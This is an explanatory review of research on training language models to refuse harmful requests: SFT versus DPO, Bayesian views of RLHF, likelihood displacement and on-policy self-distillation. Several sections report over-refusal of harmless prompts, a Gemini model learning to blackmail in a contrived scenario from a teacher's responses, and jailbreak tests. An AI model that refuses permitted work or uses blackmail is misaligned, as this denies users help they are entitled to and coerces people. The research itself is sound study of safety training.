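In Anthropic's harmlessness data, most demonstrations are bad. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 randomly sampled conversations that the dataset marks as the more harmless of a pair. In only 11.8% did the assistant decline for safety reasons or explain what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by writing nonsense, repeating the question or saying it did not understand. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse. The researchers labelled each conversation once, so the boundaries between groups depend on a single person's judgement, but small shifts in them would not change the overall finding much.

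In the calculation above, a sampler that is harmful about 62% of the time would produce that 43.7%. The calculation leaves out the confused replies, which cause a separate problem. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small older models (GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B), first with SFT on the preferred responses and then with DPO. The models refused 44 to 63% of unsafe prompts, against at most 1.4% for models trained only on the helpful part of the data. But the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs, up from 0.1%, and the models often apologised for not understanding the question. The refusal count relied on key phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it probably included some of these apologies.

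Every model went through both stages, so the experiment cannot show which one taught them to claim confusion, but it does show that DPO failed to remove the habit. Training on the contrast between two responses can make a confused reply more likely than a harmful one, but if neither response contains a good refusal, the pair gives the model no example of one.

### Training on a few hundred good refusals

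If bad demonstrations are the problem, SFT should do much better with good ones. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They decided against using Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, partly because Anthropic warns that training chat models on it is likely to produce harmful models. In one dialogue they cite, a user asks whether morning or night is better for robbing a convenience store, and the assistant replies that it isn't familiar with stealing from convenience stores.

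Instead, the researchers took 2,000 questions from a separate Anthropic red-teaming dataset and used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to turn them into instructions and write safe replies. They reviewed the replies by hand, and most were refusals. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open base model from Meta, on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with between 100 and 2,000 of these examples.

Without safety examples, 44 of the first 50 replies to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness, as scored by a separate model, fell with as few as 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, roughly 2 to 5% of the training data. The model's general ability hardly changed, and its accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, stayed at 77% regardless of the number of safety examples. The patterns were similar for LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B.

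With a larger set of 2,000 safety examples, the model responded with unwarranted caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few such harmless look-alikes. The mistake comes from imitation, but better examples might correct it without any change to the loss.

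Bianchi and colleagues also looked at MPT-7b-chat, whose training mixture included Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues. On a scale from 0 to 4, its replies to malicious instructions scored 1.65 for harmfulness, compared with 1.22 for LLaMA with 500 safety examples. MPT-7b-chat often answered that it did not understand the question, the same pattern that Chehbouni and colleagues later found. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the quality of the refusals explains the difference in scores. They also did not train a model with preference optimisation, which might have done better still.

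Earlier in 2023, the LIMA project ("Less Is More for Alignment") had already obtained strong general performance from a small set of high-quality demonstrations.

More recent work has applied the idea to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, began with about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 41,000. They sorted these into eight categories and wrote a safety policy for each. DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, then wrote a chain of thought and an answer based on the relevant policy. GPT-4o scored every example for safety, relevance to the policy and sound reasoning. The researchers kept only the 2,368 examples with full marks on all three, then cut these to 1,000 while keeping a balance of categories and sources.

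The 1,000 examples were used for SFT on smaller models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The average share of safe responses on four benchmarks rose from 45 to 93% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and from 56 to 95% for a Llama model with 8 billion. The corresponding safety-trained chat models scored 81 and 85%. SFT lowered average accuracy on reasoning tests by three points for the Qwen model and one for the Llama.

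These are large gains for imitation alone, in models that had been answering about half of the test prompts unsafely. However, a safety rate does not count false refusals, and all the training prompts were harmful, so the models may also have learned to refuse harmless requests. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) addresses this risk by pairing 2,538 harmful requests with an equal number of harmless ones that contain alarming words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote helpful answers to the harmless requests.

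### How much of DPO's gain comes from the chosen response

A bolder version of this view holds that preference optimisation itself works mostly by teaching the model to copy good responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue for something close to this. They prove that in one setting DPO nearly reduces to SFT. The chosen responses are fixed, and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model being trained. When $\beta$ is small, the weight on each pair is close to one half, and the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately

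$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_c}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y_r \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]\Big)$$

The second average is zero. Weighting the gradient of each log-probability by its probability and adding the results gives the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, and that sum is always one. Lowering the probability of the model's own samples therefore has no effect on average, leaving only the SFT gradient. This approximation omits a smaller term that keeps the model near the reference model.

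This result is surprising for harmlessness. When a developer contrasts clean refusals with the model's current responses, the contrast contributes, to a first approximation, nothing to the training effect, though the developer might expect it to contribute most of it. The approximation gets worse as the model learns to separate the two responses, because the weights on the pairs then move away from one half.

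Pan and colleagues tested their theory on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same starting model Geng and colleagues used. They collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. The table gives their results on about 42,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and higher is better throughout.

| Training | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Maths (GSM8K) |
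|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on best | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, best over the model's own samples | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| DPO, best over second best | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| DPO, second worst over worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

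The second and third rows are close, as the theorem predicts. The quality of the chosen responses also mattered for conversation, where replacing the second-worst response with the best one raised the score by 10.7 points. When Pan and colleagues changed only the rejected responses, the conversation score moved by at most 1.4 points.

But the table also contains evidence against the bolder claim. Ordinary DPO, trained to prefer the best response over the worst, beat SFT on the same best responses on all five tests. The margin was small for conversation, where SFT achieved nearly all of the gain. It was about three points for knowledge and for following instructions, where SFT left the model slightly below its starting point.

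Other studies find a larger role for the rejected response. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compared 21 ways of building preference pairs from many samples per prompt, and found that taking the rejected response from two standard deviations below the average reward was critical. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for every pairing of seven Qwen models of different sizes. The quality gap between the two responses strongly predicted the gain from DPO up to a gap of about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and wider gaps added nothing. Improving the chosen responses helped until they were about as good as what the model could already write, and made little difference beyond that.

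The disagreement about the quality of chosen responses may come partly from what each group measured. Pan and colleagues rely most on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges conversational answers, while Geng and colleagues averaged scores on eleven benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or code. Both groups agree that once the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses is wide enough, making the rejected response worse helps little. Pan and colleagues did not measure harmlessness, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

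### Where good demonstrations come from

Defenders of contrast can accept that SFT works well on good demonstrations but argue that these are hard to get. Wang and colleagues kept only one in 41 of the examples that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for them, and they relied on GPT-4o to choose which. Comparing two responses is usually less work for a person than writing a good one, and paying for skilled writers does not guarantee better results. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to write an assistant's side of conversations, and crowdworkers preferred the replies of an RLHF model about 57% of the time. By that measure, a perfect imitator of the writers would have fallen short of RLHF. Bai and colleagues advise caution about the figure, and the comparison did not involve attempts to provoke harm.

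Many of the best demonstrations also come from models that themselves learned by contrast. OpenAI had used RLHF on the GPT-3.5 models before GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the refusals for Bianchi and colleagues, and DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others. The students could learn refusal by imitation alone because their teachers had already been trained by contrast. SFT can therefore teach refusal, but its reliance on such teachers weakens the claim that developers could manage without contrast altogether.

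Contrast can also enter through the selection of data. In *STAR-S* (2026), a model reasons about safety rules and answers both harmful and harmless requests, and a separate moderation model keeps only the answers that correctly refuse or comply. SFT on these answers produces a new model, which writes the data for the next round. The filter discards the bad answers before training, so the loss never includes a rejected response. The earlier calculation suggests why repetition helps. If the only filter is the choice between two responses, and a perfect imitator of the chosen responses becomes the sampler for the next round, the harmful share falls from 50% to 30%, then to 13% and 4%.

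Some developers treat a small curated set as a first step. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes SFT on 1,000 prompts, each with four responses by DeepSeek-R1, followed by reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests.

Covering the different forms a request can take is a harder problem than cost. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" and others on the same requests phrased as instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The models trained on questions complied more often with malicious instructions, although their training had covered the same crimes. The demonstrations were sound, but rephrasing the requests still weakened the refusals.

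## The view that the base model's prior decides

No training set covers every way of phrasing a harmful request. On this view, the base model's prior determines how the model answers the requests that were left out, and fine-tuning changes that prior only to a limited extent. Almost any method will get a model to refuse if it was already close to refusing, but a model that starts far away may still comply after training on both good and bad responses. The result also depends on whether training covers the mistakes the model is likely to make, which examples written by someone else may never include.

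### RLHF as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, gave this view a mathematical form. Bayesian inference multiplies each prior probability by a factor that measures how well the evidence fits, then rescales the results so they sum to one. The ideal RLHF model has the same form. The reference model supplies the prior, and the reward acts as the evidence through the factor $e^{r/\beta}$. Korbak and colleagues show that RLHF amounts to a search for the model closest to the resulting posterior, $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the short proof, which rewrites the RLHF objective for a prompt $x$ as

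$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the weights being trained, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero and the model equals the posterior. This optimum multiplies the odds of refusal by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap in reward.

If refusing earns 0.5 more reward than complying, a judge following the Bradley–Terry model prefers the refusal only 62% of the time. But with $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the update multiplies the odds of refusal by $e^{0.5/0.1} = e^5 \approx 148$. The table shows the effect on models with different starting points, assuming that every response either refuses or complies and that all responses of one kind earn the same reward.

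| Harmful compliance before | After, with a reward gap of 0.5 | After, with a reward gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | less than 0.1% |
| 90% | 6% | less than 0.1% |
| 99% | 40% | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 87% | 4% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 31% |

The same evidence nearly eliminates compliance in a model that complied 60% of the time, but a model that complied 99.9% of the time still complies with 87% of requests. So contrast can fail against a strong prior too, even though the loss includes the rejected response. The last column shows that, in theory, a clear preference overcomes even a very strong prior. Doubling the reward gap squares the factor, and the 99.9% model's compliance falls to 4% when the judge prefers the refusal 73% of the time.

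The strong prior also causes a practical problem, because RLHF learns from responses that the model samples. If the model refuses one time in a thousand and writes 16 responses to each prompt, only 1.6% of prompts get at least one refusal. On the rest, the model complies every time, so comparing its responses gives no information about refusing.

The prior in the formula is the reference model, which has usually been through SFT, so the base model influences it only through what SFT left unchanged. SFT has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Fitting the data perfectly would erase the base model's prior on the training prompts, but SFT runs are short and leave out many other prompts. In RLHF too, the length of training may matter as much as the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping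 once the model has moved a set distance.

Korbak and colleagues admit that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$. It also doesn't explain why, in the experiments by Bai and colleagues, reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. The account usefully separates choosing a target from reaching it. Developers can pick the wrong reward, or pick a good one and fail to train a model that matches the posterior.

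### A near-perfect training score and no refusals

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe what looks like a failure to reach the target. Manacá-1B is a 1.72-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model that a Brazilian national laboratory trained from scratch. After ordinary SFT, it refused only about 1 to 3% of harmful requests. The researchers tried DPO twice on the first generation of the model and once on the second, but no attempt stopped it from complying.

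The first attempt used preference pairs from a public Portuguese dataset, with no responses from the model. It led to over-optimisation and no improvement. The third attempt used about 28,400 public pairs of harmless and harmful responses and a second public dataset. Menezes and colleagues report the same outcome but give no figures.

The second attempt is the most informative. Its training pairs came from the model itself and contrasted a good refusal with the harmful answer the model had given. A short run of 24 steps had almost no effect. After a longer run of 153 steps at twice the learning rate, the model ranked the refusal above the harmful answer in nearly every training pair, and the reward margin (the term inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss) reached 1.03. But when the model generated its own responses, it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The researchers report the same failure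 on four of its training prompts, so poor generalisation cannot be the whole explanation.

The logged figures help to explain the gap. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1.03 means that the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer had grown about 30,000-fold. That would have been plenty if all harmful answers moved together, as the table assumes, but DPO compares two particular texts. The log-probability of the refusal rose by 8.5 and that of the harmful answer fell by 1.8. If the refusal has forty tokens, a rise of 8.5 makes each token only about 24% more probable on average, so an opening such as "I can't" that started at 1% would reach roughly 1.2%. The many harmful answers that appeared in no pair remained as available as before.

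Menezes and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis. The training margin compares how the model rates two finished texts, with all the preceding words supplied. When the model writes on its own, the first token largely determines whether it refuses, and that token may not change if the model strongly tends to comply and there are few training pairs. The researchers advise developers never to take the margin as a sign of success without checking what the model writes.

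The prior may not be the only cause, because the run was also short. A margin of 1.03 corresponds to a DPO loss of about 0.31, down from 0.69, so there was still something to learn. The Index model was trained with the same $\beta$ and learning rate on more than 100,000 pairs. A longer run on Manacá might have worked, though it might also have damaged other abilities.

SFT on refusals did work. Following a method from the Japanese project LLM-jp, the researchers built 1,539 refusal examples from 465 harmful requests and mixed them with helpful answers to harmless requests and general instruction data. The first version refused all 16 harmful test prompts but also half of the 34 harmless ones. Raising the share of general data from 11% to 49% cut false refusals to 24%, and adding more helpful answers, including ones for people in crisis, cut them to 12%.

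On larger tests, the final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests that it had not trained on, and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. The researchers read the six responses that an automatic check had not counted as refusals and found only one real safety failure.

The two methods never trained on the same data, and the first two DPO attempts used an earlier model, so the results don't isolate the effect of the loss. They still cast some doubt on the view that imitation falls short because the prior is strong, since imitation overcame a very strong prior here on new requests. A likely reason is that the SFT loss keeps falling until the refusal becomes probable in absolute terms, while the DPO loss can fall a long way with the refusal still improbable.

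### Deleting examples and replacing them

The Manacá researchers supplied refusals directly. Developers often take the weaker step of looking through the SFT data and deleting examples they don't like. In June 2026 the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind published experiments on why deletion works "surprisingly poorly". One explanation they considered is underspecification, which means that the training data do not determine how the model should behave on some kind of prompt, so the model falls back on its pretraining prior. Deleting a bad example cannot fix this, because it leaves the behaviour unspecified and the model still relies on its prior.

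The team studied three traits of a Gemini model after SFT:

- Negative emotion: expressions of distress when a user repeatedly tells the model it is wrong, scored from 0 to 10.
- Date confusion: doubts that the year is really 2026, when summarising documents from that year.
- Blackmail: threats in a contrived scenario that gives the model both a motive and an opportunity.

To find where these traits came from, the team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only the source of the responses. The prompts came from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that did not show the traits. One set of responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, one was the original Olmo data (written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1), and two came from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

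The model showed both date confusion and blackmail when trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when trained on the original Olmo responses to the same prompts. With the other two teachers, the model's scores broadly followed the teachers' own. The source of the responses therefore explained most of the difference in these two traits.

The team then mixed the Gemini and Olmo responses. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce date confusion, and the reverse mix removed it. But when the team deleted those prompts and kept Gemini's responses for the rest, date confusion hardly changed. They found the same pattern for blackmail with the 540 prompts that led either model to role-play.

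This evidence suggests that replacing each harmful chosen response with a good refusal would work better than removing the pair, which was the remedy the previous view suggested. A model can still learn a trait from related examples after a filter has removed the obvious ones. None of the three traits is compliance with harmful requests, so this applies to harmlessness only by analogy.

Google DeepMind began with seven explanations for the failure of filtering. The experiments weaken several of them, to different degrees for different traits.

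| Explanation | What it proposes | How it fares |
|---|---|---|
| Simple generalisation | Mild examples slip past the filter and teach stronger forms | Still open |
| Subliminal learning | Text from a model with the same starting weights passes on traits unrelated to its content | Weakened, since teacher and student had different starting weights |
| Persona from pretraining | SFT tells the model it is Gemini, and it adopts a character learned in pretraining | Simple versions weakened, since the three traits behaved differently |
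| Persona from post-training | The remaining examples still imply an assistant with the trait | Still open, with mild support |
| Underspecification | The prompts leave the behaviour unsettled, so the prior fills the gap | Weakened for date confusion and blackmail, open for negative emotion |
| Bad prompts | Certain prompts cause odd generalisation whoever answers them | Weakened for date confusion and blackmail |
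| Pretraining lock-in | Any SFT data would produce the trait | Weakened for date confusion and blackmail |

The mild support for a persona learned in post-training comes from runs that mixed the two sources at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses, as expected if the model were gradually inferring what kind of assistant it was. Fewer Gemini responses were needed to increase blackmail. Using them for only 89 prompts, all from a safety dataset and all refused by Gemini or Olmo, was enough.

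For two of the three traits, the teacher's responses mattered far more than the prior. The prior better explains the third, negative emotion, which fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which teacher was used. The Gemini base model also expressed more of it than Olmo's base model after training on the same Olmo data, which suggests a difference in what the two had learned in pretraining. The team could not tell whether the original Gemini prompts left the behaviour undetermined or came with responses that taught frustration.

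### Learning from the model's own responses

If the base model's prior is the problem, developers need to know where it goes wrong. One way to find out is to sample responses from the model being trained. These responses are called on-policy data, while those from people or other models are called off-policy data.

Suppose a model has learned to open with a refusal but tends to continue, "although the usual tools for this are...". Clean refusals written by another author never contain that continuation, so SFT on them never corrects it directly. Responses sampled from the model include it as often as the model tends to write it, and a judge can then score those responses lower.

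To test when this matters, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, invented rewards whose best responses were either rare or common under the reference model. When the reward favoured very short responses, which the reference model seldom wrote, DPO clearly beat SFT on the preferred responses, and reinforcement learning worked better with fresher samples. When the reward favoured responses of average length, SFT did about as well as DPO, and the freshness of the samples made little difference.

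Tajwar and colleagues conclude that supervised methods can be enough when good responses are already likely. When they are not, sampling from the model and pushing down bad responses both help, and combining them helps most. DPO also beat SFT in their tests with real preference data, on models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. None of the tests concerned safety. Applied to refusals, their rule would favour a contrastive method such as DPO for a model like Manacá that almost never refuses, yet DPO failed there and SFT succeeded. However, the rule is based on what the reference model is likely to write, and the amount and quality of the data can easily matter more.

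In RLHF, a reward model learns from the original preference pairs and then labels samples from the model being trained. The labels can't contain any information that the pairs lacked, so it isn't obvious why the samples should help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* makes this argument and then shows that sampling helps anyway. Its experiments used DPO to train models to summarise posts, on either fixed pairs or new ones. For each new pair, the model wrote 25 summaries of a post and a reward model picked the best and worst. The data and the starting model were otherwise the same. Sampling raised the model's win rate by about 10 to 12 percentage points.

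Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn to judge from limited data, and training against it then rules out many poor ways of writing. They tested this by making the two tasks about equally hard. The benefit of sampling shrank to around one point when the model had to write two-word summaries, and disappeared when the reward was word overlap with a particular reference summary.

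For harmlessness, the strength of this explanation depends on the kind of refusal a developer wants. Recognising a set of break-in instructions is surely easier than writing a tactful refusal that offers safe help. But a bare refusal is short and easy to write, much like a two-word summary, so sampling may add little if that is all the developer wants. The information argument is also weaker when a separate safety classifier judges the samples, since the classifier may add information that the original pairs did not contain.

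### Whose refusals to learn from

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this question directly on safety in *More is Less*. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with SFT and then DPO, using the same 10,000 safety prompts but varying the source of the responses. In one version, the model wrote several responses and a reward model picked the best and worst. In others, the chosen response came from GPT-4o, a larger open model or a person, and the model being trained wrote the rejected one.

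The source of the responses hardly affected scores on general benchmarks. On jailbreak prompts, the models trained only on their own responses were the safest, and those that learned to prefer a stronger model's responses were the least safe. When the chosen responses came from GPT-4o, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, but the models remained easy to jailbreak. The researchers think DPO had taught the models to distinguish GPT-4o's responses from their own by style. A simple classifier could also separate the two easily, which supports this explanation. As with Manacá, the training score looked excellent but behaviour barely improved, although the Manacá pairs came from the model itself.

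The developers of the Index model also had to choose between human-written and self-generated refusals, and their preference for self-generated ones fits the same explanation. The *Index SLM Technical Report* gives an example of each for a question about creating a harmful computer virus. The human-written refusal apologises, says it can't answer "for now" and invites another question. The self-generated one names the request and says it can't give steps for it. The human-written refusal could follow any question, and a refusal that generic might well teach a model to refuse too much, whoever wrote it. The example therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from who wrote the refusals. The developers published no figures for the comparison.

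A newer method, on-policy self-distillation, uses the model as its own teacher. The student writes a response to a harmful request. The teacher, a copy of the same model whose prompt also contains instructions on refusing, computes its own probabilities for each next token in that response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This corrects the student at each point where its response departs from what the teacher would have written, without using a rejected response.

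In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared several such methods with reinforcement learning and with SFT on STAR-1, the 1,000 refusals by DeepSeek-R1. EOPSA is their version of self-distillation that trains only on selected tokens. Safety in the table is the average share of harmful prompts the model handled safely.

| Training | Who wrote the responses | Qwen3 1.7B: safety | Qwen3 1.7B: false refusals | DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B: safety | DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B: false refusals |
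|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | Another model | 88% | 23% | 92% | 29% |
| ThinkSafe | The model, in advance | 79% | 3% | 70% | 4% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | The model, during training | 84% | 13% | 85% | 8% |
| Basic self-distillation (OPSD) | The model, during training | 83% | 7% | 76% | 5% |
| Self-distillation with carefully designed instructions (OPSA) | The model, during training | 89% | 11% | 93% | 13% |
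| EOPSA | The model, during training | 91% | 6% | 96% | 15% |

SFT on another model's refusals made both models much safer, so imitating another model did not prevent them from learning to refuse. But it also caused false refusals, the risk that the safety scores in the original STAR-1 study did not measure. Methods based on the model's own responses caused far fewer false refusals, but most also made the models less safe than SFT did. In this comparison, which EOPSA's inventors ran, only OPSA and EOPSA beat SFT on both measures for both models.

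Liu and colleagues found that the further the untrained student had gone into its own unsafe response, the less often the teacher could bring it back to a safe ending. Long samples therefore contain many corrections that come too late to help. EOPSA starts with responses of at most 128 tokens and allows longer ones once the teacher can reliably steer them to a safe ending.

It also discards most of the tokens that remain, because much of the difference between teacher and student is stylistic. In one test, the researchers trained only on tokens where the teacher's word choice shifted the response towards considering risk, such as replacing "make" with "check". There was fewer than one such token per response on average, but training on them raised the safety score to 89%. Training on tokens where teacher and student already agreed on the most likely word gave 79%, despite using more than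 a hundred tokens per response. The decision to refuse seems to depend on very few tokens, which fits the Manacá researchers' point about the first token.

*PolicyAlign* (2026) reports a smaller difference in the same direction on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters answered 94.4% of these prompts before safety training, 81.6% after SFT and 88.8% after self-distillation.

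Training a model on its own refusals can still make it refuse many harmless requests. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B on its own refusals of requests for political persuasion. Unsafe responses on three broader sets of harmful prompts fell from 26% to 0.14%, but false refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. Adding matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests largely solved the problem on new pairs of the same kind, where false refusals fell from 33% to 4%, while refusals of the harmful requests fell only from 92% to 88%.

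## The case that contrast can weaken refusals

Preference optimisation can make a model refuse less often, even when every prompt in the training data is a harmful request. The DPO loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between two responses, and the gap can widen while both become less likely. Suppose training moves the log-probability of the refusal from −40 to −50 and that of the break-in instructions from −30 to −60. The gap has shifted by 20 in the refusal's favour, so the loss falls as much as if the same shift had come from making the refusal more likely. But the probability that both responses lost must go to other responses, and the model becomes less safe if it goes to a different set of instructions rather than another refusal.

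*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "likelihood displacement" to this fall in the probability of chosen responses. The paper calls it benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

### Preferring "No" over "Never"

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on large datasets, long responses or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues first looked for it with a single prompt and one-token responses. The prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. After a short round of SFT on one-word answers, they ran DPO on one prompt for 100 steps. They repeated this with ten different prompts for each model and pair of words.

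Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" reduced the average probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest. Within five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the biggest gainers in all eight runs where training was stable.

The reversal did not last. By step 25, the probability of a separate token, lower-case "no" with a leading space, had risen by 0.90, so the model's answer again disagreed with the statement. In Gemma-2B, words for yes gained noticeable probability in only a few runs. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of yes took its place. The experiments clearly show that displacement can happen with short responses and little data, but they are weaker evidence that it permanently reverses the meaning of a model's answers.

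The reversal comes from how a model computes its logits. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. Every token $v$ has its own list, the unembedding $W_v$, and its logit is the inner product $\langle W_v, h \rangle$, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. To raise the logit of "No" relative to that of "Never", gradient descent moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. Any component the two unembeddings share cancels out of this difference.

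Suppose each list has two entries, one for negation and one for emphasis, with "No" at (2, 0), "Never" at (3, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, −1), which points away from negation because "Never" is the more negative word. Adding this difference to $h$ changes the logit of "No" by −2, that of "Never" by −4 and that of "Yes" by +1. If their probabilities were 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 before the change, they are 0.30, 0.002 and 0.70 after it. "No" is now more likely relative to "Never", but "Yes" has become the most likely answer.

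Training also changes the unembeddings, which pushes "No" up directly and can outweigh this effect. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token does worse the more closely its unembedding aligns with the rejected token's.

### How training on refusals reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested real refusals, using two chat models from 2024 that already refused most harmful requests. They took 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and had each model write two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both responses were of the same type, the researchers used a general reward model to choose the better one. They then trained each model with DPO for one pass over about 370 of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

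On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on the test prompts were similar. Before training, Gemma wrote two refusals to a prompt about how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. After training, it complied. No part of the training rewarded answering harmless questions, so helpfulness cannot explain the change.

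The likely cause is that for more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals. Such a pair, like "No" and "Never", contains no information about whether to refuse, and because the responses are so similar, training makes the chosen one less likely too. Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences were not the cause. Results were also similar with IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever wider one.

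Training only on pairs with two refusals lowered refusal rates, and so did training only on pairs with two compliant answers. The second result is harder to explain, because displacement in that case took probability away from harmful answers, and some of it could have gone to refusals. The theory predicts when a chosen response will lose probability, but Razin and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to say in general which responses will gain it.

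The size of the drop also depends on the training settings. For each model, the researchers used the largest of five learning rates at which the loss still fell, and a lower rate might have caused a smaller drop. But refusals disappeared within only about twelve updates, the result of a single pass through the data in batches of 32.

### Measuring similarity with the CHES score

To find the pairs that cause displacement, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

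$$\text{CHES}_x(y_c, y_r) = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the model represents the two responses similarly. The second is the squared norm of $H_c$, which equals the first term when the responses are identical. Identical responses therefore score zero, and clearly different ones usually score well below zero. A rejected response that is longer than the chosen one can push the score above zero, because its sum has more terms. For the refusal data, the researchers replaced the sums with averages to remove this effect of length.

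For example, if the preferred response is a refusal with an average embedding of (3, 1) and the rejected response is another refusal at (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1. If the rejected response is instead a set of instructions at (−1, 3), the score is 0 − 10 = −10. A higher score predicts more displacement.

The score simplifies an exact formula for how fast the chosen response's log-probability changes at a given moment. The formula gives each pair of token positions its own coefficient between −2 and 2, while the score sets every coefficient to one. Razin and colleagues found that on average over 69% of the coefficients were positive, and the score still predicted displacement well. When they ran DPO on groups of 512 UltraFeedback preference pairs with different scores, the chosen responses lost more probability in the groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with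 the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

### Filtering the pairs or adding an SFT term

On the refusal data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop in refusals. Another remedy is a mixed loss, which resembles ORPO but adds the imitation term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

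The table compares both remedies with DPO on "gold" pairs. Various models wrote the responses in these pairs, and people labelled one response in each as a refusal and the other as compliance.

| Training | Chosen log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Chosen log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
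| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

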